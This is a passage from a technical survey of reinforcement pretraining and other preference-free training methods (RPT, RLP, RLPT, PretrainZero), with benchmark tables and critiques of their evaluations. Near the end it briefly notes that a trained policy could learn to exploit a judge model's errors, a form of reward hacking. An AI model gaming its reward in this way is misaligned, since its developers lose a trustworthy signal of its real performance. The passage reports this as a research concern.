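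Fan and colleagues call this reward-based scaling. It trains a separate reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps scores near zero, so it is an alternative to RLHF's human labels, not a form of DPO. Allowing the text to be cut mid-sentence raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models recognise the better answer, by up to 7.7 points, while cutting only between sentences raised it by 0.8. They attribute the smaller gain to easier comparisons, because their method of keeping sentences whole filled each batch with unrelated passages that were easy to reject.

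The 7.7-point gain was for a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. The model improved by 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, even though it was trained only on mathematical text. Its overall score was still low, at 36.2%. A version built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 57.0%, while Skywork's 3B reward model, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%.

The researchers then used the Qwen version as the reward in GRPO and trained two Llama chat models on mathematics. As a control, they repeated the runs with the reward model as it was before any training on web text, when the layer that produces its scores was still random. The table gives accuracy in percent.

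| Reward model | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 8B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained control | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The score rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, but the untrained control accounts for 13.1 of those 15.2 points. The web text beat the control in all four columns, by 0.7 to 2.1 points, so its effect is probably real, though small. Each figure is also the best of five epochs on the test set, which inflates the results in every trained row.

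There is less evidence on safety. Besides RewardBench, Fan and colleagues used ToxiGen, where the reward model chose among several answers about whether a statement is hateful. Accuracy generally rose with the number of answers, especially for larger models. But this measures whether a model can classify hateful text, not whether it would write any. They tested the GRPO runs only on mathematics, so the results don't show whether training on this reward makes a model more or less safe.

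### What a judge inherits

The reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B meets even the strictest definition of avoiding human preference data, because that is a base model and the pairs come from web pages. The GRPO experiments don't meet it, because they start from chat models. SPIN and correctness-based pairs can meet it if the starting model has had no preference training, as was the case with the classifier-labelled film reviews. Geng and colleagues' version of delta learning doesn't meet it, because the Qwen and Llama models that wrote the answers were also chat models.

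AI feedback most clearly fails to remove human preferences, because developers train judge models to align with them, as *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* notes. Most developers want this, because it gives them a cheap copy of human judgement. The remaining human influence matters if someone claims to have removed it, or if the earlier labellers wanted something different from the new model's users.

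On average, an AI judge agrees with a human rater about as often as a second human does. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between raters in Anthropic's data. But the biases of different human raters partly cancel out, while a single AI judge repeats the same biases in every pair. Curci and colleagues list length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing among the things that sway such judges. In Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained on the size rule.

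Preference data can favour longer answers even without a judge. In OLMo 3's unfiltered chat data, a fifth of the chosen answers were at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected ones when GPT was the judge, and at least 564 tokens longer under the size rule, because large models tend to write more. The developers kept only chat pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on some mathematics benchmarks, but the developers accepted that because staff almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal "vibe tests". They also used these tests to help choose the final model, so human preferences still influenced the result after the labelling was done.

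## Reinforcement pretraining with a reward for the correct next token

In reinforcement pretraining, a model reads part of a document, reasons in writing about how the text continues, and makes a prediction. A program checks the prediction against the document, so the method needs no preference pairs. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, introduced the first method of this name, RPT, in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They argue that preference data is expensive and that RLVR is short of questions with checkable answers, whereas any token in a document can be the answer to a question about the text before it. RPT is an extra stage for a model that can already write and reason, not a replacement for ordinary pretraining.

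The idea of reasoning before each token is slightly older. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, to write a short thought after every token of a web page. The reward for a thought was the log-probability that the model then gave to the next few true tokens, minus the average for all the thoughts sampled at that position. Training on mathematical web pages raised accuracy on GSM8K from 5.9% to 10.9%, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 36.3% to 47.2%. General web text gave smaller gains (to 8.1% and 42.6%). The thoughts barely improved prediction on average, because most tokens are easy to predict without them. For example, the next token after "the person is run-" is almost certainly "ing". The thoughts helped mostly with hard tokens, such as the name of the theorem that a proof uses next.

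### The task and the reward

RPT keeps the written reasoning but makes the reward pass or fail:

r = 1 if the prediction matches the true continuation exactly, as far as it goes, and stops where a token ends; otherwise r = 0

In the paper's example, the model is given "Electric force grows with charge", and the text continues "size and decreases with distance squared". The predictions "size" and "size and" each get a reward of 1 because both are exact prefixes of the true continuation and end on a token boundary. "Siz" gets 0 because it stops inside a token, and "magnitude" gets 0 because it doesn't match the text, even though it would also make a good sentence. The program compares bytes instead of tokens, so it can check predictions that span several tokens. But a longer prediction gets no more reward than a single token and has more chances to be wrong, so the reward does not encourage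 the model to predict further ahead.

RPT trains the model to always guess the most likely next token, while the ordinary pretraining loss trains it to match the probability of each possible token. Suppose that in some context the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Under RPT, guessing in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always guessing A earns 0.6.

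Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, object to this. If a text says that Mary works in a hospital with patients and other medical staff, and continues with "Mary is a", the next word could reasonably be "nurse" or "doctor". A model that already favours "nurse" will earn a reward whenever the next word in the text is "nurse", and may learn to write reasoning that presents it as the only possible answer. Dong and colleagues tried softer rewards, including one that gave a wrong prediction partial credit equal to the probability the model had assigned to it. They report that these generally worked about as well as the pass-or-fail reward, but give no figures.

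### Filtering, rollouts and the update

To avoid spending time on easy tokens, Dong and colleagues first ran a model with only 1.5 billion parameters over the text. At each position they calculated the entropy of its prediction,

H = −Σ p log p

over the 16 most probable next tokens. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and an even spread over k tokens gives log k. RPT trains only on positions where the entropy is above a threshold.

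At each of these positions the model writes eight rollouts, each with a chain of thought and a prediction, and GRPO compares them. If two of the eight predictions are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and the others have about −0.38. The update makes all the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely, including their reasoning, and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. A rollout with sensible reasoning and an unlucky guess is penalised like any other wrong one.

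The model learns nothing when all eight predictions are right or all eight are wrong, which must have happened most of the time at first. Before training, with the prompt that Dong and colleagues used, the model got 3.0% of single attempts right, and 8.5% of groups of eight contained a correct prediction. At that rate, the model would have learned from only about 22 of the 256 positions in a batch. Another wording of the prompt doubled the success rate to 6.0%, but they left such improvements for later work. Halfway through training, they started using dynamic sampling, a technique from ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) that discards groups with identical rewards and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

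### The experiment and its results

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. They trained it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, after setting aside 200 problems for validation. Training ran for 1,000 steps without a KL penalty, so the policy was not penalized for diverging from the starting model.

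They sorted the validation tokens by the starting model's entropy, using thresholds of 0.5 for the easy split, 1.0 for medium and 1.5 for hard. Even the easy split leaves out tokens with an entropy below 0.5. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.5 corresponds to probability spread evenly over about 4.5 tokens. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted correctly.

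| Model | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Direct prediction | 41.90 | 30.03 | 20.65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Direct prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| RPT-14B | Reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

RPT-14B beat direct prediction by three to four points on each split, and its average matched that of the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill. But RPT-14B almost certainly used more computation per prediction, because it writes a chain of thought before predicting a token, while the larger model predicts in a single pass.

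Accuracy also rose steadily with training compute, and Dong and colleagues found that a power law fit the trend closely. But they fitted the curve's three free parameters to six checkpoints, between steps 100 and 1,200, so the fit is weak evidence of what would happen with much more training.

RPT also improved performance on exam questions. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. Accuracy on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions rose from 86.0% to 91.5%, and the average without them still rose by 1.9 points. The subject scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per subject and 2,800 in total. If so, the 2.2-point gain on MMLU-Pro is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

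The paper's text gives RPT-14B a lead over the 32-billion-parameter model of 7 points on SuperGPQA and about 22 on MMLU-Pro, but the paper's own results show gaps of 1.8 and 14.6 points. The larger figures match RPT-14B's lead over the 14-billion-parameter model. Both comparisons are between RPT-14B with reasoning and a model without it, so they mostly measure the value of reasoning.

Finally, Dong and colleagues tested whether RPT prepares a model for RLVR. They trained three models on 256 questions with checkable answers and evaluated them on 200 others.

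| Model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| The same, after ordinary next-token training on the RPT text | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| RPT-14B | 56.3 | 58.3 |

The paper concludes that RPT provides a stronger foundation for RLVR. RPT-14B was 5.6 points ahead of the starting model after RLVR, but it was already 5.1 points ahead before, so almost all of the advantage comes from RPT itself. The size of the advantage is also quite uncertain, because the test had only 200 questions.

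### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

R1-Distill could already reason about mathematics problems, but writing a chain of thought before predicting the next token cut its accuracy on the hard split from 20.43% to 1.41%. RPT then added 22.3 points, of which 19.0 only brought the model back to its accuracy without reasoning. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in Qwen3 1.7B, from 19.2% to 7.4%. Reasoning about the next token is an unfamiliar task, and RPT probably spends part of its training teaching the model to do it at all.

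Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, found the same pattern when they reproduced RPT with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Throughout training, they tested the model on 2,048 tokens that had passed an entropy filter. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55%, while accuracy without reasoning stayed at about 48%. They conclude that the filter doesn't select tokens that require reasoning. That may be slightly too strong, because some of the 48% will have been lucky guesses. Still, by the end of training, reasoning added only about seven points over direct prediction.

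They also found that the model's reasoning became shorter during training and settled into a few templates that completed the immediate phrase. Dong and colleagues had drawn a more favourable conclusion by counting keywords in their own samples. RPT-14B used "hypothesis" words such as "probably" far more often when predicting tokens than R1-Distill did when solving problems. But guessing the next word of a text calls for "probably", so the count may reflect the task more than the quality of the reasoning. In one of their published samples, the model's reasoning is about whether the next token might be a space or a new paragraph.

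### Missing comparisons

The validation problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so RPT-14B had been trained on competition solutions in the same style, while the models that predicted directly had received no extra training on such solutions. Some of the gain of three to four points could come from learning how these solutions are written. A model trained on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss would control for this. Dong and colleagues trained one, but they report only its scores on mathematics questions, not its next-token accuracy.

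On those questions the control model's score fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, so beating it proves very little. Tang, Fang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the solutions in such datasets are short and contain no trial and error, so training on them alone disrupts the long chain-of-thought format that a reasoning model depends on. If they are right, the drop was mostly a loss of format, and a model without that format should be less vulnerable. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), whose method in *RLP* outscored RPT in a matched comparison, gave the base version of Qwen3 1.7B more ordinary pretraining, and its average on mathematics and science benchmarks went from 30.3% to 30.9%.

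They also point out that starting from a distilled reasoning model makes it unclear whether RPT would help a base model. RPT's reward uses no preference data, but the starting model, R1-Distill, learned from the outputs of R1, whose training included tasks without checkable answers. Human preferences may therefore have influenced RPT-14B indirectly, so the experiment doesn't clearly avoid them under the strictest definition.

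Dong and colleagues call RPT "general-purpose" because in principle it works on any text, but they trained only on mathematics and acknowledge this as a limitation. Shen and colleagues trained models with an RPT-style reward on about 45,000 positions from narrative prose. This lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 58.5% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and from 50.5% to 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Scores on most of the other benchmarks fell less. The Qwen model got better at picking the right next word on several tests, so it had learned the task without becoming more capable in general.

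Shen and colleagues did not replicate the experiment exactly. They used ordinary chat models, trained them only briefly, and included the reward as a baseline for their own method. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that the gains from mathematics will carry over to other text.

### The cost of reasoning about one token

Ordinary pretraining learns from every token of a passage in one pass. In RPT, the model writes eight chains of thought to learn from a single token, and each may run to about 8,000 tokens. The main experiment trained on at least 256,000 predictions, which required at least 2 million chains of thought. If these averaged 500 tokens, the model wrote about a billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining would get 256,000 predictions from about two novels' worth of text.

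The true number of rollouts is probably higher. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that with dynamic sampling, reported steps count only updates to the model, and the actual amount of sampling can be several times larger. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the policy changes with every update, so the model has to keep generating new rollouts instead of reusing stored ones, and the slowest rollouts determine how long each step takes.

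In their controlled test, Tang, Fang and colleagues examined whether RPT is worth this much computation. They used 421,000 short mathematics solutions without chains of thought and 152,000 long chains of thought written by a stronger model. They trained one version of their model on the long chains with SFT and then on the short solutions with RPT, a second on both together in a single stage of SFT, and a third without the short solutions. They then applied the same RLVR to all three.

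On six sets of competition problems, the model without the short solutions averaged 59.0%, the RPT model 64.2% and the mixed SFT model 67.4%. So the model learned something useful from the text through RPT, but it learned more through SFT, and RPT used over 60 times as many GPU hours on the same solutions. Even with that much compute, RPT covered at most about 655,000 positions in a corpus of 530 million tokens. This limited coverage doesn't fully explain RPT's lower score, because adding an RPT stage after the mixed SFT brought no improvement.

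Before RLVR, the mixed SFT model ranked last. It averaged 27.5% across nine benchmarks, around 20 points below the others, because it often skipped its reasoning or answered in the wrong format. RLVR quickly fixed these problems. RPT did worse than ordinary training in this study, which is the fairest comparison of the two so far, though it covers only mathematics and a single mixing ratio.

Later methods try to reduce the computation spent on reasoning. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) gives the model a budget of reasoning tokens that shrinks during training, and penalises rollouts that greatly exceed it. *LoopRPT* avoids written reasoning by using a model that passes its internal state through the same layers up to four times before it predicts a token. In the version with 2.6 billion parameters, accuracy on hard tokens rose from 34.4% to 37.2%, while the average number of passes fell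 from 3.5 to 2.3.

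## Reinforcement pretraining with graded and sentence-level rewards

In RPT, a thought that makes the right token far more likely earns no reward if the model still predicts a different one. Two methods from autumn 2025 change the reward. NVIDIA's RLP rewards a thought according to how much it improves the prediction, while Tencent's RLPT has the model predict a whole sentence and rewards any wording with the right meaning.

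### How RLP scores a thought

In RLP, the model reads part of a document and writes a chain of thought about what comes next, but it doesn't have to commit to a guess. The reward depends on the probability that the model gives to the true next token after the thought, compared with the probability that a second copy of the model gives to the same token without one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who presented RLP at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, define it as

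r = log p_model(true next token | text, thought) − log p_copy(true next token | text)

If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.20 and the thought raises the model's probability to 0.50, the reward is log(0.50/0.20), or +0.92. If the thought lowers it to 0.10, the reward is −0.69.

Averaging this reward over the tokens that could come next, weighted by how often each one does, gives

average r = cross-entropy of the copy − cross-entropy of the model after the thought

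Ordinary pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, so RLP has the same goal but reaches it indirectly. Its updates change only how likely the model is to write each thought, with no separate term that raises the probability of the true token. However, the same network writes the thoughts and predicts the tokens, and its loss on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, fell from 1.77 to 1.50.

The logarithm removes RPT's incentive to put all the probability on the most likely token. In the earlier case, the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the copy's probabilities match these, a thought that raises A's probability to 99% earns +0.50 when A comes next and −3.69 when B does, for an average of −1.18.

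After every training step, the copy's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the current model's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain that the model would drift too far from a frozen copy for the comparison to be useful, while a copy that always matched the model would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

In the published algorithm, though, the copy has no effect on what the model learns. The model writes 16 thoughts at each position, and a thought's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, multiplied by 16/15. The copy's score is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels. For example, thoughts that lead to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 have rewards that differ by log 5 whether the copy's probability is 0.20 or 0.40. The remaining reward is essentially the one in *Quiet-STaR*, which also compared each thought with the average of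 its group. When the researchers varied the speed of the copy, the overall score ranged from 38.8% to 39.5%, but those differences are noise if their code follows the published algorithm.

Because only relative reward matters, the model also learns from groups in which every thought makes the prediction worse. With rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, training makes the last two thoughts more likely and the first two less likely.

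RLP allows much longer thoughts than *Quiet-STaR* did, and its results depend heavily on the length limit. Training lowered the model's overall score from 34.0% to 11.5% when thoughts were limited to 64 tokens, but raised it to 38.9% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and to 42.2% with 2,048. In one published example, a news item about a school ornament competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The model's thought is that the article is listing contest logistics and will probably go on to what the winners receive. This thought is about the article's content, unlike the RPT sample, which was about whether the next token was a space.

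### RLP's results

The main experiment used the base version of Qwen3 1.7B and a billion tokens of general pretraining text. The reward could apply to every token, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to only one random token per document. They compared RLP with continued pretraining on the same text, then gave every model the same SFT and RLVR. The scores are averages, in percent, over mathematics and science benchmarks.

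| Extra training | Before SFT and RLVR | After SFT and RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Continued pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

These averages are slightly too low, because the paper adds up five mathematics scores and divides by six. Dividing by five raises every figure by around two points and leaves RLP's lead almost unchanged. That lead is larger in science and general knowledge than in mathematics. The corrected mathematics average was 29.2% at the start, 36.9% after continued pretraining and 38.1% after RLP, so continued pretraining alone gave most of the improvement. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, continued pretraining lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 42.0%, while RLP raised it to 56.1%.

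RLP uses far more computation per document, so the fairer test gives both methods the same amount. The researchers ran RLP on 170 million tokens of Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning questions and answers, and continued pretraining on 6 billion tokens from the same source. The larger figure counts the text that the RLP model wrote as well as the text it read. If anything this favours continued pretraining, because generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one. RLP scored 43.4% and continued pretraining 38.0%. (These averages leave out one very hard competition, so they are higher than those in the table.)

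This is good evidence that RLP's gains don't come from computation alone, but only for text that already consists of questions and worked answers. RLP also reached 42.1% on 170 million tokens of web text, but that result had no equal-compute control. On the billion tokens of general text, RLP scored 40.9% and continued pretraining scored 35.6%, in a comparison that matched the amount of text but not the computation.

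The comparison with RPT also depends on the data. When both methods trained on Nemotron-CrossThink with the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP scored 42.9% and RPT scored 35.7%, barely above the starting model. The gap was much smaller on OmniMATH, the competition problems that RPT's developers had used, where RLP scored 43.4% and RPT 41.7%. RPT received rewards on more tokens there, which may partly explain the smaller gap. NVIDIA ran both methods, so its version of RPT may not have been the best possible one.

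The most striking result comes from Nemotron Nano 12B v2, an NVIDIA model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers took a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining, after 19.8 trillion tokens, and trained it with RLP on another 250 million tokens. The comparison model had ordinary pretraining up to 20 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | Ordinary | RLP | Ordinary, then SFT and RLVR | RLP, then SFT and RLVR |
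|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| Mathematics | 61.4 | 65.3 | 70.2 | 74.9 |
| Science, most probable answer | 34.5 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| Science, sampled answers | 32.5 | 61.4 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

However, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 57.2% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and from 80.0% to 78.7% on MATH500. After SFT and RLVR, the ordinary model scored higher on science questions when the researchers sampled several answers to each and averaged the results. RLP's lead in science therefore depends on how the model generates its answers.

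The overall lead also shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. RLP had raised MMLU accuracy from 54.1% to 78.8%, but 250 million tokens are unlikely to have taught that much new knowledge to a model already trained on nearly 20 trillion. More likely, the base model had already learned many of the answers, and RLP taught it to reason before answering and to give the answer in the expected form. SFT teaches those things too, which would explain why the lead shrank. The same explanation could apply to an earlier checkpoint, from a fifth of the way through pretraining, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.6% to 81.4%.

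### RLPT and the judge of meaning

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about a passage and then predict the next sentence instead of the next token. In a second task, the model fills in a missing sentence using the text before it and the sentence after it. A judge model compares each prediction with the original and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning matches and 0 if not. The model makes eight predictions for each passage, and GRPO compares them.

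In one example, a mathematics exercise asks how many legs a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (tiny arachnids) have in total. Five pupils give different answers, and the passage ends after showing that the total must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The model worked out the remainder for each pupil's answer and predicted a sentence naming Edith, whose 82 is the only answer that fits, as the original text did. Predicting a single token rarely requires that much reasoning, although many sentences don't require it either.

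At first, the judge accepted a prediction only if it meant exactly the same thing as the next sentence. This was too strict, because one sentence may contain a single formula and the next an entire solution, and predictions often ran past the end of the target. The researchers changed the rule so that a prediction had to match the beginning of whatever followed, and both rewards and benchmark scores rose. But in later runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, all eight predictions were still wrong for roughly 70% or more of passages, and those passages gave GRPO no training signal.

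Before RLPT, the researchers ran SFT on instruction-following examples, because a base model doesn't follow instructions well enough to attempt the task. They also added curated question-and-answer data for mathematics to the web text, so the mathematics results don't come from ordinary text alone.

RLPT raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The next table gives the mathematics results, including those on AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

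| Training after SFT | MATH500 | AMC23 | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 46.0 |
| RLPT | 87.4 | 77.1 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 51.8 |
| RLVR | 89.1 | 76.3 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 52.5 |
| RLPT, then RLVR | 90.6 | 79.7 | 42.1 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 54.3 |

RLPT alone did almost as well as RLVR alone, but its average gain shrank from 5.8 points to 1.8 once both models had been through RLVR.

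### The 2026 version of RLPT

The 2025 experiments had no control model given ordinary training on the same text. Li, Li and colleagues added one in the 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They also dropped the missing-sentence task and Qwen3 4B, and used a billion tokens of public web text. This version does not mention the curated mathematics set. Every model in this table started with the same SFT, and the scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

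| Training after SFT | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 58.7 | 33.4 |
| Next-token training | 38.5 | 56.9 | 31.3 |
| RLPT | 42.6 | 61.5 | 35.9 |
| RLVR | 41.9 | 61.9 | 35.9 |
| Next-token training, then RLVR | 43.3 | 60.8 | 36.4 |
| RLPT, then RLVR | 44.3 | 64.1 | 38.2 |

The paper's headline gain for Qwen3 8B is 4.6 points over next-token training. Only 2.8 of those points are an improvement on the SFT model. The other 1.8 arise because next-token training made that model worse.

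Qwen3 8B is the only model in both versions. On the three benchmarks the versions share, RLPT's average gain over SFT was 2.3 points in 2025 and 3.1 in 2026, so the results agree fairly well. The later version has no result comparable to the large AIME gains of Qwen3 4B.

More of the benefit remained after RLVR than in 2025. All three models still led the SFT model with the same RLVR by more than two points, compared with about 2.5 to 2.8 points before RLVR. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference, because in 2025 the researchers tested the final models only on mathematics, the subject that RLVR trains. For Qwen3 8B in 2026, RLPT's lead on the five mathematics benchmarks fell from 2.6 points to 1.4 after RLVR, while its lead on the three broader ones grew from 3.1 to 3.7.

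Training Qwen3 1.7B on the whole text once takes 51 GPU hours with next-token training and would take 26,126 with RLPT, about 512 times as many. The actual runs covered 6% of the text. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at equal GPU hours, and RLPT still did better. However, next-token training was lowering the model's scores, so more GPU hours were unlikely to help it.

### RPT, RLP and RLPT compared

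| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Next token | Next token | Next or missing sentence |
| Reward | 1 or 0 | Any positive or negative number | 1 or 0 |
| What earns a reward | An exact match | A higher probability for the exact token | The same meaning |
| Where it applies | Tokens that pass an entropy filter | One random token per document | Sentences of moderate length |
| Other models in use | A small model for the filter | A lagged copy of the policy | A judge for every prediction |
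| Starting model in the main experiment | Distilled reasoning model | Base model | Model after SFT |

RLP has the densest reward per thought. If eight thoughts all lead to wrong guesses, RPT and RLPT provide no learning signal, while RLP can still favour the thought that came closest. But RLP's reward isn't necessarily denser per document. A 200-step run of RLP used only about 102,000 positions, while a run of RLPT used about 524,000 sentences.

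RLPT is the least strict about wording. In the earlier example about electric force, where the next word is "size", RPT gives no reward for "magnitude", and RLP rewards a thought only for making "size" more likely. RLPT's judge should accept either word. None of the three methods rewards a continuation that is as sensible as the original but goes in a different direction, so they all sometimes penalise good reasoning about open-ended text.

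RLPT depends on another model more than the other methods do, because it needs a judge. The default judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but much smaller judges seem to work about as well. After 128 steps, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 41.7% with gpt-oss-120b and 41.1% and 41.5% with two judges of under 2 billion parameters, up from 40.0% after SFT. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could learn to exploit the judge's errors, as it can with any learned reward.

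The judge only decides whether two passages mean the same thing, a much narrower task than deciding which answer people would prefer. Still, RLPT relies on a chat model for its reward and on instruction data for its initial training, so it doesn't clearly meet the strictest definition of avoiding human preference data. RLP comes closer because its reward uses only the text and the model's own probabilities. Even so, the pretraining data for Nemotron Nano 12B v2 contained text written by other models, including Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA had trained with DPO.

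Li and colleagues report averages of 42.6% for RLPT, 39.0% for RPT and 37.6% for RLP, all with Qwen3 1.7B. This ranking is misleading because they ran RPT themselves from the same SFT model as RLPT, but copied RLP's scores from NVIDIA's paper, where RLP started from the base model. SFT alone reached 40.0%, higher than both RPT and RLP. Measured from its own starting point, RLP gained about 7 points, RLPT gained 2.6 and RPT lost 1.0, but a base model has more room for easy improvement. SFT on only 100,000 examples raised the base model by nearly 11 points, which supports the idea that much of RLP's effect on base models comes from teaching them how to answer questions.

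### An independent test of RLPT

Tang and colleagues also tested RLPT in their controlled study comparing RPT with mixed SFT on short mathematics solutions. After RLVR, the RLPT model averaged 63.6% on the six sets of competition problems, 4.6 points more than the model that never saw the short solutions. An outside group has therefore found that RLPT learns something from text. But it did no better than RPT and, like RPT, did worse than mixed SFT despite using far more computation.

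The benefit hardly extended beyond mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, the RLPT model scored 56.3% and the model without the short solutions scored 56.9%. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 74.9% and 74.0%. Adding RLPT after mixed SFT lowered the scores on four competition sets by 1.3 points on average. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted sentence was often a direct continuation of the one before it, which the model could write without much reasoning.

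This study used only mathematical training text, so its results don't establish how well RLPT works on general web text. Neither Tencent nor this group reran RLP, so the evidence for it still comes from NVIDIA.

### Later methods

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PretrainZero*, tried to do without the judge, the SFT stage and the question-and-answer data. They trained base models on Wikipedia alone, with a reward of 1 for an exact match. When they selected tokens by entropy, as RPT does, training soon stalled because every group of predictions was entirely right or entirely wrong. They argue that high-entropy tokens in competition solutions are usually difficult but learnable, whereas in ordinary web text many are noise. Choosing tokens at random worked better.

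In their own method, the model chooses what to predict. It reads a paragraph, selects a few words to hide, and tries to recover them from the text on both sides. It gets eight attempts at each selection, and the reward is the share of attempts that fail, or 0 if they all fail. A selection recovered in two of the eight attempts earns 0.75, and one recovered in seven earns 0.125. This pushes the model to choose words that are hard but possible to work out, and to choose harder ones as it improves.

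Qwen3 4B's average score rose from 32.4% to 39.6% after 2,000 steps, compared with 35.4% when the hidden words were random. Continued pretraining on the same articles lowered the score to 15.9%. That model scored 0.04% on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so it had probably stopped answering in the required format. Training with random hidden words is therefore the better control, and the method beat it on all four models tested, by 1.8 to 4.2 points.

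Xing and colleagues then applied 400 steps of RLVR. The model with their training reached 40.5%, and the one without it 37.9%. The lead fell from 7.3 points to 2.6, about a third of its original size, much as RLPT's lead on mathematics had shrunk in 2025. *PretrainZero*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, is probably the clearest demonstration so far that this kind of reward can work on ordinary text, starting from a base model, but it doesn't include the mixed SFT control that beat RPT and RLPT.

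*Reinforcement Mid-Training* uses reinforcement learning for the tokens most likely to need reasoning and the ordinary next-token loss for the rest, so the model still learns from the whole document.

Reinforcement learning in "pre-train space" differs from reinforcement pretraining, despite its name. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model answer mathematics questions and check the answers, as in RLVR, but remove the question from the context when they update the model. Training therefore changes how likely the reasoning is in general, not only in response to that question. Reinforcing correct answers in this way made the model worse. Penalising wrong ones briefly and then switching to normal GRPO raised Qwen3 4B's average on six benchmarks to 57.5%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO throughout. The reward comes from 7,500 problems with known solutions, so the method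 is still limited by the shortage of checkable questions that reinforcement pretraining was meant to overcome.

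## Reinforcement pretraining on the text of one domain

Domain-specific reinforcement pretraining applies reinforcement learning to ordinary text from one field, such as novels or medical textbooks, and computes the reward from that text. Suppose a hospital has a thousand case reports. Continued pretraining would train a model to imitate them token by token. RLVR would need someone to turn them into questions with recorded answers, such as "What is the diagnosis?". In reinforcement pretraining, the model would read the first part of each report, reason about the case, and predict what the doctor wrote next. The reward would depend on how well it predicted that text.

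RPT's developers trained with it only on competition mathematics, and NVIDIA tried RLP on several collections of text, so part of the evidence on single domains is already familiar. Mathematics is the easiest case, though, because it already has plenty of questions with checkable answers. The method would be more valuable in fields that have a lot of good writing but few such questions.

### When a field's own writing is a good answer key

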